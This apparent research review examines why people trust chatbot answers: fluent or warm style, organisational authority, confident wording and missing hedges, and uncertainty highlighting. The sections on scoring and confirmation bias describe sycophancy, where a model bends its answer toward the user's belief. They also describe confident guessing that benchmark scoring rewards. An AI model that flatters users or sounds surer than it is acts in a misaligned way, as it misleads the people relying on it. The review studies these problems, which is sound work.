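The rate of one paper in 277 (0.36%) is a product of factors that aren't known separately, so it doesn't show how often authors miss fabricated references. The rate would be the same if authors took references from a model for 10% of papers, 36% of those lists contained a fabrication, and authors missed it 10% of the time, or if they took references from a model for only 1% of papers, the same 36% of lists contained a fabrication, and they missed it every time. The tenfold rise since 2023 is just as ambiguous, because it could come entirely from more authors using AI, with no change in how carefully they check.

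## Fluent, friendly and authoritative presentation

The style of an answer may also affect what a reader believes, but unlike a citation, it gives her nothing to compare with the claim. Good writing, friendliness and authority are separate cues that may work in different ways, though researchers often treat them as one because chatbots tend to have all three.

Processing fluency is how easily a person takes in a text. It depends on the reader as well as the writing, since a chemist can easily read a paragraph of organic chemistry that most other people would find difficult. Conversational manner is how much an answer reads like a person chatting, for instance because it addresses the user directly or expresses warmth. Authority is the impression that a claim comes from a source that should be reliable on the subject, such as an expert, an institution or a machine that people regard as objective.

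Fluency, friendliness and authority are separate qualities, and none of them makes a claim true. "Emperor Xianmu of the Hua Dynasty introduced silk in 2500 BCE" is easy to read but not friendly, and Xianmu is fictional. "Great question! You can thank Emperor Xianmu for that scarf" makes the same false claim in a conversational tone. If either sentence appeared in the help window of a museum's website, it would also have the museum's authority.

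### Text that is easy to read

In 1999, the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the easily legible statements to be true more often than chance. A common explanation is that familiar statements are easier to take in and are often true, so people treat ease as a sign of truth. Ease is a poor sign of truth in a model's answers, because its sentences are usually easy to read whether or not they are true.

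Communication scientists at Radboud University studied how fluent writing affects users' ratings of a chatbot. According to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, the main result was that users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers.

That comparison changes both fluency and accuracy, so the equal ratings show that the gain from fluency roughly matched the loss from errors, but not how large either was. Readers who miss an error have no reason to lower their rating for it, so both effects may have been small. If readers did notice the errors and marked the system down for them, fluency must have had a larger effect.

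People whose task is to find faults can also rely on style. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had evaluators judge answers from several anonymous models in three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-formed but wrong answers as credible. They also tended to confuse separate criteria, such as correctness and relevance. But the researchers changed both the tasks and the rating forms between rounds, so denser tasks may not be the only cause.

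*Between Knowledge and Care* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "fluency illusion" for polished language that makes medical advice seem more authoritative than its content justifies. Seven endocrinologists scored four AI models' answers to questions about type 2 diabetes. The models did well on factual explanation and lifestyle advice, but consistently worse on reasoning about medication. A patient who judged by the writing might not notice that the medication advice was weaker. The study did not vary how polished the answers were, so it did not measure how much polish adds to belief.

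There is also evidence that clear writing does not always increase trust. In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023) asked 606 people to each read two Wikipedia introductions and two ChatGPT texts of about the same length, on four topics including Canada and the Academy Awards. Participants found ChatGPT's texts clearer and more engaging, but no more competent or trustworthy. Wikipedia's introductions are quite readable, so the difference in fluency may have been too small to matter. The researchers had checked ChatGPT's texts and found no major mistakes, so the experiment can't show whether clear writing makes errors harder to notice.

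### Conversational and warm chatbots

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a conversational manner makes people trust false health information. They told 477 participants they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared list, received incorrect information, and then rated the information's credibility. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

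The assistant's style was either highly conversational or less so. The researchers crossed this with four ways of handling verification, which makes eight groups of about 60 people:

| Verification option | What participants encountered |
|---|---|
| None | The answer alone |
| Warning | A small icon saying that the information might be incorrect |
| Required check | A button they had to click before continuing |
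| Optional check | A button they could click if they wanted to |

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that people found false information more credible when an AI assistant was more conversational. A warning icon alone did not reduce their trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check the information, and nearly half of those given that option used it.

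People who chose to click may already have been more doubtful, so checking may not have caused their lower trust. The required check avoids this problem because participants were randomly assigned to it. But the assistant gave only false information, so the experiment cannot show whether checking helps people tell true claims from false ones or makes them doubt everything. The conversational style might also have made true answers more credible, but the experiment could not test this.

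Liao and Sundar explain the effect of style through the machine heuristic, a rule of thumb in which people use their general beliefs about machines to judge the information a machine gives them. The heuristic can be positive, when people believe that machines are objective, accurate and unbiased, or negative, when they believe that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgments or detect emotions. On this account, a chatty assistant does not seem mechanical, so people are less likely to apply the negative heuristic and discount what it tells them.

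The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the effect. In an earlier conference abstract with the same design and number of participants, Liao and Sundar instead attribute the higher trust to the "social presence heuristic", which means roughly that people respond as if someone were there. The two explanations may be compatible, since an assistant that feels like a person probably also feels less like a machine.

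In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested friendliness, one part of a conversational manner. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot, and half of the answers were wrong. For example, the chatbot might name the *Anopheles* mosquito as the single man-eating animal responsible for the most deaths, when the correct option was the Champawat tigress. Participants could search the web or consult other chatbots.

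Some participants talked to a neutral chatbot and others to a warm one, which opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. The warm answers were rewritten versions of the neutral ones, with the same factual content. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often.

Warmth made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, unless it also raised their agreement with right answers. The experiment is small for settling this, with only about 300 responses to each chatbot's wrong answers, so a difference in agreement would have to be about 8 percentage points to stand out clearly from chance. Participants also found the neutral chatbot fairly warm, so the two styles differed less than the emojis suggest.

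In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin had people take a difficult quiz with a chatbot and found that they were less susceptible to its hallucinations when it was polite. Politeness is different from warmth, since a chatbot can be courteous without praising the user's question. Perhaps people feel less awkward disagreeing with a courteous chatbot than with an enthusiastic one. Nobody seems to have compared the effects of politeness and warmth directly.

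A warm style can also come with more errors. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) describes research in which models trained to be warmer had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as giving medical advice and correcting conspiracy claims. If the original model were wrong 10% of the time, its warmer version would be wrong 20% to 40% of the time. A person who took warmth as a reason for trust would be putting more trust in the less accurate version, and she couldn't easily discover this because she would normally see only one version.

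### Wrong advice compared with no advice

An AI model's answer can affect people even when it isn't especially friendly and has no famous name attached. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that online text seldom mentions, so the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was nearly always wrong. Participants could write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank.

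In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could consult one. When the experiment was repeated with stored answers, which avoided technical failures, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the later experiments, when no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and people with AI answered 9.2% correctly. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it rose from 29.6 without AI to 75.9 with it, on a scale from 0 to 100.

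In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside each question. Some participants also earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The last column of the table is 100% minus the other two.

| | Correct | Declined to answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 27% | 35% | 38% |
| AI, no money at stake | 7% | 1% | 92% |
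| No AI, money at stake | 27% | 39% | 34% |
| AI, money at stake | 14% | 7% | 79% |

With no money at stake, the AI raised the share of wrong answers by 54 percentage points. Of these, 34 points came from a drop in declined questions and 20 from a drop in correct answers. The advice therefore filled gaps in people's knowledge with wrong answers and also replaced answers that many of them would have gotten right on their own.

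Under the payment rule, people gain on average by answering only if their chance of being right is above 50%. The percentages in the table imply that people without AI lost about 4 cents each over the six questions, and people with AI lost about 39 cents. People followed the AI less when money was at stake. When they could choose whether to consult it, they did so for an average of 5.3 of the six questions with nothing at stake and 4.5 with money at stake. In the last experiment, having money at stake doubled the share of correct answers among people who saw the AI's advice, but that share was still only about half the share among people who saw no advice.

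Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice could not have been sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but participants had no obvious way of knowing that. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google often answered five of the six questions correctly, and someone used to them could reasonably expect help with a film question. The experiments show how much harm wrong advice can do, but they don't show whether people were foolish to take it.

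The scoring may also exaggerate the loss of accuracy. One question asked what vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. The correct answer was a Toyota Aygo, but the researchers also accepted "a car". The model's answer was a Fiat 500, so a participant who copied it was presumably marked wrong, while one without AI who guessed "a car" was marked right. This could account for some of the gap on that question, but it does not explain why people stopped saying "I don't know".

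These experiments compared AI advice with no advice. No group received the same wrong answers from a person, a website or an unlabeled hint, so the results don't show whether the effect depends on the advice coming from an AI. A stranger's note saying that the turtle was purple might also have stopped people from leaving the question blank. Participants never learned the model's name, so a familiar brand cannot explain the effect.

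Marcoccia and colleagues contrast their results with earlier research in which people typically moved only about a third of the way from their own estimate toward an adviser's. The contrast suggests that people may defer more to AI, but a person who has no idea what color the turtle was has no estimate to move from. To show that people defer to AI in particular, an experiment would have to present the same advice with different labels for its source.

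### Why people discount AI and still follow it

Experiments that do vary the label often find that people trust AI less. In one, 1,059 participants found information about nanoparticles in sunscreen more credible when it was attributed to a scientist than to an AI chatbot. Li and Aral also reported lower trust in search answers labeled as AI, though the difference could easily have been due to chance. These results seem to conflict with the film quiz, in which participants eagerly adopted an AI's answers.

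Much of the conflict arises because some comparisons are between a chatbot and an expert, and others are between a chatbot and the person's own judgment. Suppose someone thinks her own guess about sunscreen has a 30% chance of being right, a chatbot's answer 75% and a scientist's 85%. If an experiment shows her the same text labelled as a chatbot's and as a scientist's, she will rate the chatbot's version lower. If she has only the chatbot's answer and her own guess, she will follow the chatbot. The numbers are invented, but someone can consistently hold all three opinions.

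The diabetes patients Chen and colleagues interviewed similarly said that a doctor's word would override the AI's. But they rated AI tools about 9 out of 10 for convenience, and several found them useful for preparing for short appointments. A patient who trusts her doctor more than AI may still act on the AI's advice on the many days when she has no appointment.

The type of measurement also matters, because label experiments usually ask people to rate credibility, while the film experiments recorded what people answered. A label might lower a rating by a fraction of a point and still leave the AI's answer as the best one available. A conversational style could also offset some of the doubt a label raises if, as Liao and Sundar suggest, it keeps people from thinking of the system as a machine.

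Beliefs about machines can also work in the AI's favor, particularly for tasks that seem to call for impartiality. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 291 American adults to evaluate a human or automated fact-checker. The fact-checker either found evidence, looked for telltale features of fake news, or used a method it did not explain. People trusted it more when its interface brought the positive machine heuristic to mind. This is a correlation, so people who already trusted the system may have been more willing to describe it as objective. Still, the finding is a reason to expect the effect of an AI label to depend on the task. The belief that machines have no feelings could make people trust an AI less when it gives advice on grief but more when it judges a news story.

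### When the chatbot belongs to an organization

A chatbot on a company's website can carry the company's authority, which qualifies Magnus's point that a chatbot has none of its own. Customers have good reason to believe what an airline tells them about its fares, because the airline sets them.

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book flights after his grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot told him he could travel first and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on his ticket. This was false, because the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and Air Canada later refused to refund the difference. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

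The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, and Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have read it there. The tribunal replied that he had no reason to know that one part of the airline's website was accurate and another was not. According to the tribunal, Air Canada also suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the company responsible for everything on its site.

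As in some of the search answers that Li and Aral collected, a link to the correct policy did not protect Moffatt. But Moffatt had less reason than most readers to check. Someone who doubts a general chatbot's claim about silk can consult a historian or a museum, whereas the best source on an airline's fares is the airline, and Moffatt was already on its website.

The case provides little evidence about modern AI models. The conversation took place before ChatGPT's public release, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. The case also involved only one customer, so it cannot show how often people believe false statements from a company's chatbot, or how many would have doubted the same statement if they had seen it elsewhere.

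Few experiments have tested what a name or logo adds. The closest is the one by Huschens and colleagues, which also varied the page design. About 200 people saw the texts in ChatGPT's interface, about 200 in Wikipedia's, and about 200 as plain text, and all three groups found them about equally credible. This is mild evidence against a large effect of ChatGPT's branding in 2023, when many participants had never used such a system. The experiment did not test the name of a bank, hospital or government agency, which people may have trusted for decades.

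A brand could make people more or less likely to accept a false claim. A hospital's name might make a false claim about ginger and cancer more convincing, because patients assume that a doctor has approved what its chatbot says. Or it might make them more alert, because they expect to act on the answer. To test this, researchers would need to show people the same true and false answers in the same interface and change only the organization's name. Neither the health assistant in Liao and Sundar's experiment nor the unnamed model in the film quizzes allows that comparison.

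## Confident wording and missing signs of doubt

Writers who are unsure can say so with hedges, which are words such as "I think" and "maybe". "I think silk production began around 2500 BCE, but I'm not certain" is about as easy to read as "Silk production began in 2500 BCE", but it gives readers less reason to believe the date. Hedges are the most familiar kind of uncertainty signal, which is any sign, in words, numbers or color, of how likely a claim is to be wrong.

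The word "confidence" can refer to the model, the text or the reader. A model's internal probability is the probability it assigns to an answer. Language models write by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text, so on a multiple-choice question researchers can read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D. Expressed confidence is how sure the wording sounds. Reader confidence is how likely the reader thinks the answer is to be right. A model might give 2500 BCE an internal probability of 46%, state that date without hedging, and leave a reader 95% sure of it.

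### Calibration

Probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the answers are right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 of its answers a 90% probability of being right, and 54 of them are right. It gives the other 40 a 60% probability, and 24 are right. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated. But if the model words all 100 answers equally confidently, a reader might be 90% confident in each of them, even though only 78 are right.

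The standard measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers group the answers by confidence and calculate

ECE = Σ (n<sub>m</sub> / N) × |average confidence in group m − share right in group m|

where n<sub>m</sub> is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. The model's ECE is 0. The reader's is |0.90 − 0.78| = 0.12, because all her answers fall into one group. The difference between the two is called the calibration gap.

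A reader can be calibrated without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. If this reader learned the model's average accuracy and gave every answer 78%, her ECE would fall to 0, but she still would not know which 22 answers were wrong. The area under the curve (AUC), the ranking test that Zhang and colleagues used, separately measures discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. With ties counted as half, the reader's AUC is 0.5, no better than guessing, and the model's is 0.71.

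Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured both gaps with real models in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025). In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States each read a model's answers to 40 questions, with its usual explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

| Model | Questions | Model's AUC | Readers' AUC |
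|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but readers received very little of that information. Readers also overestimated how often the models were right. This is probably due in part to how the researchers chose the questions. They spread them roughly evenly over the models' internal probabilities, which gave hard questions more weight than usual. GPT-3.5 got only 55% right and PaLM 2 got 50%, so a reader who expected the models' usual accuracy would have been too confident. The readers' low AUC is harder to explain this way, since readers who expected too much could still have ranked the right answers above the wrong ones.

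In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", in three lengths. Less certain wording considerably lowered their confidence in the answers, and longer explanations raised it. The extra length did not help them spot errors, with an AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

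### Matching the words to the probability

As a remedy, Steyvers and colleagues proposed that a model use the "not sure" wording when its internal probability is below one threshold, "sure" when it is above a second, and "somewhat sure" in between. Both gaps narrowed for all three models under this rule, but only in a simulation. Participants in the second experiment had seen wordings chosen without regard to the model's probability. The researchers later kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the probability, so no participant used a system whose wording was consistently informative.

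The remedy also did not improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. People who learned that an answer was doubtful still didn't know the right one, and they might have gained more if they had been free to look it up.

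In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can learn how far to trust a system's wording. Participants played 50 rounds of a trivia game with an AI agent. In each round, they could rely on the agent's answer, gaining a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong, or say they would look the answer up, for no points. When the agent sounded sure only of right answers and hedged only wrong ones, people made the best choice in 97% of rounds.

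In another version, Marvin gave five wrong answers in confident wording during the first 20 rounds. People made the best choice 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% afterwards, even though the wording had become fully reliable. When Marvin instead hedged five correct answers, people made the best choice 66% of the time early on and 98% later, so the harm didn't last. Each group started with only 25 people, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth, so ordinary users may learn less well than these results suggest.

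Most users also don't get feedback after each answer. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 187 people who use AI models, most of them in Germany or Switzerland. Of these, 49% said that encountering hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant one. Some of the 31% had apparently just learned about hallucinations from an example in the survey.

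### A plain statement sounds confident

Zhou and colleagues also showed 25 people only the first words of an answer and asked whether they would rely on it. About 90% relied on openings such as "I'm certain it's", and about 10% relied on hedged ones. Nearly 90% also relied on openings that expressed neither certainty nor doubt, such as "The answer is".

Participants had only the wording to judge, so these percentages overstate its effect in normal use. The strong result for plain statements is still informative, and Grice's account of conversation would predict it. Cooperative speakers mention their doubts, so listeners assume that a speaker who mentions none has none. Words like "definitely" may do additional harm, since readers in Park and colleagues' experiment flagged fewer errors when the reasoning included them.

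Zhou and colleagues tested nine models in 2023 and found that, with an ordinary prompt, no more than about 5% of the models' answers contained any expression of certainty or uncertainty. When the researchers asked for such expressions, the models sounded certain more often than they hedged. Answers that sounded certain were right more often than hedged ones (53% versus 32%), but a reader who trusted the certain answers would still have been misled almost half the time.

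### Why models leave out doubt

Most tests of AI models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that can correctly answer 70 questions out of 100, and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others, scores 70 if it answers "I don't know" to the other 30 and 77.5 on average if it guesses. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that hallucinations persist partly because developers optimize models for tests like these. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely used tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA and SWE-bench.

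A penalty for wrong answers would change the incentive. If a wrong answer costs k points and the model's chance of being right is p, guessing pays only when

p − k(1 − p) > 0, or p > k / (1 + k)

If a wrong answer loses one point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and if it loses three points, only if it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, want to change the scoring of the tests that already dominate leaderboards, which they think would achieve more than adding more tests of hallucination.

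Scoring helps explain why models guess, but it is a weaker explanation for why the guesses sound so sure, because "I'm not sure, but B" can earn the same point as "B". Human ratings are a more likely cause of the missing hedges. Zhou and colleagues found that models hedged more often than they expressed certainty before reinforcement learning from human feedback, and less often after it. They also tested short answers on a publicly available reward model, the kind of model that predicts human ratings during this training. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, statements that expressed certainty scored 0.82, and hedged statements scored −1.86.

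The human ratings behind that reward model show a much weaker preference against hedging. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they preferred. Hedged answers may have been worse in other ways, such as being wrong more often, so the raters may not have been reacting to the doubt itself. A modest preference in the data could still become a strong one in the trained model.

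Steyvers and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a further cause. Once a model has written an answer, it continues with text that fits that answer, so its explanation sounds assertive regardless of the probability it had assigned to the answer.

### What more recent models do

Recent models hedge, but not reliably when they are wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. A reader who believed only the unhedged answers would therefore accept 75.3% of the wrong answers and 88.9% of the right ones. The wording distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.56 (chance is 0.5).

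The models were wrong on over 40% of these questions. If a model that is wrong only 10% of the time hedged at the same rates, the chance that a hedged answer was wrong would be

(0.1 × 0.247) / (0.1 × 0.247 + 0.9 × 0.111) = 0.20

A hedge would double the risk of error from 10% to 20%, but four out of five hedged answers would still be right. The absence of a hedge would be even less informative, lowering the risk only to 8.6%.

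Some of the questions lacked essential information, as if a user had asked when "the empress" invented the spindle without saying which empress. Any answer to these questions relied on a guess about what was meant, and 52.0% of the answers were wrong. The models hedged these wrong answers about as often as their wrong answers to complete questions (27.3% and 22.3%, a difference that could be chance). Only 27 of 471 answers included a stated assumption or a mention that something was missing.

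Asking a model to state its confidence as a number does not necessarily help. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes 2023 work by Tanneru and colleagues in which models reported an average confidence of 94% regardless of how good their explanations were. It also describes a training method by Eikema and colleagues that made models' hedges better match their uncertainty, so the problem is at least partly fixable. Other influences on wording may be harder to notice. Jackson and colleagues found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious, which is when a person might most need to know the odds.

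### Hedging in other languages

Words of doubt can mean less in a language where people use them often. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had three models answer 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, with an expression of confidence in each answer. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's expressions were weak, such as "I think". In Mandarin, 80% were strong, compared with 42% in English. When GPT-4o used a strong expression, it was wrong 11% of the time in English, 15% in Japanese and 18% in Mandarin.

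The researchers then recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions with the first words of an AI's answer, half in English and half in their other language, and chose whether to rely on the answer. Japanese bilinguals were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. This is reasonable if a Japanese speaker would say "I think" about almost anything, because the phrase is then weak evidence of doubt. The finding also means that a hedge that works in English may not have the same effect when translated.

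Rathi and colleagues estimate the danger by multiplying how often people rely on strong expressions by how often those expressions are wrong. For GPT-4o, the result is 7.5% in English and 11.7% (0.789 × 0.149) in Japanese. The calculation covers only answers with strong expressions and ignores how common such answers are, so we can't tell from it whether Japanese users end up with more false beliefs overall. GPT-4o was also somewhat less accurate in Japanese to begin with (77%, compared with 81% in English).

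### Adding hedges at random

An obvious remedy is to make models express more doubt. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, and half of those answers were wrong. For one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers hedged answers at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

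People who saw AI responses without hedges answered 63.9% of the questions correctly. Accuracy was 72.8% with first-person hedges, a statistically significant increase, and 67.9% with impersonal hedges, which was not a significant increase. People who had no AI and could search for themselves did at least as well, at 74.2%.

Comparing hedged and unhedged answers within each group shows the effect of the hedge itself. The acceptance rates below are calculated from the paper's estimates of how often people were correct, and d′ is calculated from those rates.

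| Answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group, no hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 |
| First-person group, hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 |
| Impersonal group, no hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 |
| Impersonal group, hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 |

First-person hedges made people accept fewer answers, both correct and incorrect, and people told the two apart about as well as they did without hedges. They did this less well with impersonal hedges, though the difference may be due to chance. Because the hedges were placed at random, they could have helped people tell correct answers from incorrect ones only by prompting them to check. People in the first-person group did report some extra checking. They said they searched the internet themselves for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones.

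Hedges helped overall in this experiment because half of the answers were wrong. Suppose instead that a model answers 1,000 such questions, gets 900 right and hedges all of them. At the rates measured in the experiment, first-person hedges would lead people to reject about 27 more right answers and only about 8 more wrong ones. Impersonal hedges would lead them to reject about 105 more right answers and 15 more wrong ones. A general disclaimer under every answer has the same weakness.

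Even when an answer had no hedge, people in the first-person group were correct on 43.6% of the questions that the AI got wrong, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw hedges. Seeing occasional hedges may have made them more careful even with answers that had none. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from separate statistical models.

Microsoft now recommends first-person hedges in its design guidance, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and need testing with real users. There is little evidence that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones. Agreement with the AI did not differ significantly between the two hedged groups, and within the groups the impersonal hedge reduced agreement more, from 84.7% to 70.9%, compared with 79.5% to 73.4% for the first-person hedge. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system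 again, which gives companies a reason to leave them out.

Hedges based on a model's own uncertainty should work better than random ones, but hedging correct statements can cancel much of the gain. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which people judged an AI partner's turns in a joint task. When hedges were based on the model's uncertainty, 69% of the hedged turns were wrong. Hedging reduced acceptance of those wrong turns from 57% to 41%, but it also reduced acceptance of the right ones from 87% to 49%. At those rates, hedging 100 turns would lead people to reject about 11 more wrong turns and about 12 more right ones. The experiment was small, and even the drop for wrong turns could be due to chance. When the researchers hedged only wrong turns, acceptance of right turns did not change significantly.

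### Highlighting the doubtful part

A hedge at the start of an answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. If a paragraph on the history of silk gives the right century but the wrong emperor, opening with "I'm not sure, but" casts equal doubt on both, while highlighting can mark only the emperor's name as uncertain.

In an experiment reported in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti and colleagues, 2023), people used an AI search tool to choose between cars. On one question, the tool gave a large SUV a very small cargo space because it had used the measurement with the seats up. People seldom asked a follow-up question about the figure when it wasn't highlighted. More of them did when a color marked it as uncertain, and the highlighting more than doubled the share of correct decisions.

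The conditions were favorable for highlighting because the color marked the one number that mattered and people could question it immediately. Ratings of the search experience were somewhat lower with highlighting, falling from 4.2 without it to 3.9 when only uncertain figures were marked and 3.7 when certain ones were marked too. Like hedges, highlighting may make a product slightly less pleasant to use even when it leads to better decisions.

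In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) found no such benefit. They gave 148 IBM employees short biographies written by ChatGPT and asked them to judge whether statements in them were correct. In these biographies, 43% of the facts were wrong. Each of the five groups saw a different version of the text, and participants could check a Wikipedia page.

| Version | Correct judgments | Opened the Wikipedia link |
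|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 78% | 58% |
| Wrong facts highlighted in orange | 66% | 37% |
| Right facts highlighted in blue | 78% | 60% |
| Wrong facts removed | 86% | 59% |
| Wrong facts made vague | 90% | 56% |

Human checkers had labeled the facts in advance, so the orange marks were accurate. A participant who treated everything in orange as false should have made very few mistakes. But the participants who saw the highlighting had the lowest score and opened the link least often. With about 30 people in each group, neither difference from the group with unmarked text was statistically significant. Perhaps some people didn't understand the color or took it as a sign of importance. They may also have relied on the highlighting instead of checking the facts themselves.

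Removing wrong facts or making them vague led to significantly better judgments than highlighting them, though not significantly better than leaving the text unmarked. In the vague version, "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s". The vaguer sentence is less likely to be false, and readers lose little if the original detail was wrong. But real software would sometimes blur or delete true details, and readers couldn't tell which. Do and Geyer avoided this problem by using human labels. People in these two groups no longer saw the false statements, so their better scores don't show that they were better at spotting errors.

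Highlighting can also mark the evidence for an answer. *HoT* (2025) tested colors that linked the facts in a question to the places where a model's reasoning used them. People judged answers about 15 seconds faster with this highlighting, but they correctly judged only 55% of the wrong answers, compared with 84% of the right ones. The highlighting made people more likely to accept an answer, so marking evidence may counteract marks that show doubt.

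Uncertainty signals can also fail because people don't notice them or learn nothing new from them. In *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, Kellij and Kerstholt showed 606 Dutch participants a video of a chatbot briefing a first responder at an emergency. Some participants learned beforehand that the chatbot was about 75% reliable, some also saw colors marking its more and less certain statements, and the rest received neither. This information had no significant effect on trust, which averaged between 4.7 and 5.0 on a seven-point scale in every group.

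Only about 60% of the people who saw the colors, and about half of those who got just the percentage, later remembered receiving any information about reliability. People also had little reason to change their minds when told the chatbot was 75% reliable, because those who had been told nothing already guessed 69% on average. People could have used the colors to decide which statements to doubt, but a single rating of trust in the whole chatbot cannot show whether they did.

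## Agreement with what the user already believes

Unlike an answer's detail, citations and hedges, its agreement with what a reader already believes varies from reader to reader. People who have heard the legend that an empress discovered silk will probably believe in Empress Zhilian more readily than people who haven't.

People tend to favor claims that match what they already believe, which is often called confirmation bias. When the claims come from a chatbot, at least four different things can be happening.

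| What happens | Example |
|---|---|
| The claim fits what the user knows | She knows that silk comes from China, so a Chinese empress sounds likely |
| The user examines welcome claims less closely | She looks up an answer that contradicts her but not one that agrees |
| The user asks a leading question | "Which empress invented silk?" instead of "How did silk production begin?" |
| The model bends its answer toward the user | She writes that she thinks it was Zhilian, and the model confirms it |

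Users tend to accept answers that fit their beliefs and to check them less carefully than answers that don't. Their beliefs can also change the answer they get, through leading questions or through sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes its answers less accurate. A model that argues for a user's view isn't always sycophantic, since the user may have asked it to. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) therefore tests separately whether models follow requests to support or challenge a belief, and whether information about the user's belief changes their answers without such a request.

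### When agreement is evidence

Trusting an answer more because it fits one's beliefs can be perfectly rational. Suppose a user is 80% sure that silk production began in China and not in India. She asks a model that gets such questions right 75% of the time, whatever the user thinks. If it says China, the chance that China is right becomes

(0.8 × 0.75) / (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25) = 0.92

If its answer is India, the same rule gives that answer only a 43% chance of being right. She should trust an answer that matches her belief much more than one that contradicts it, because that makes good use of what she knows.

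This changes if the answer depends on what she said. Suppose the model repeats the user's own view 60% of the time and answers independently otherwise. It now agrees with her 90% of the time if she is right and 70% of the time if she is wrong, so its agreement should raise her confidence only to

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.84

If a model always repeats the user's view, its agreement gives her no evidence, and a user who is 80% confident in a claim should stay at 80%. But if she thinks the model is independent, getting it to agree three times will raise her confidence to 99%. If the model only sometimes repeats her view, its disagreement is as informative as that of an independent model, because it never disagrees when it is repeating her.

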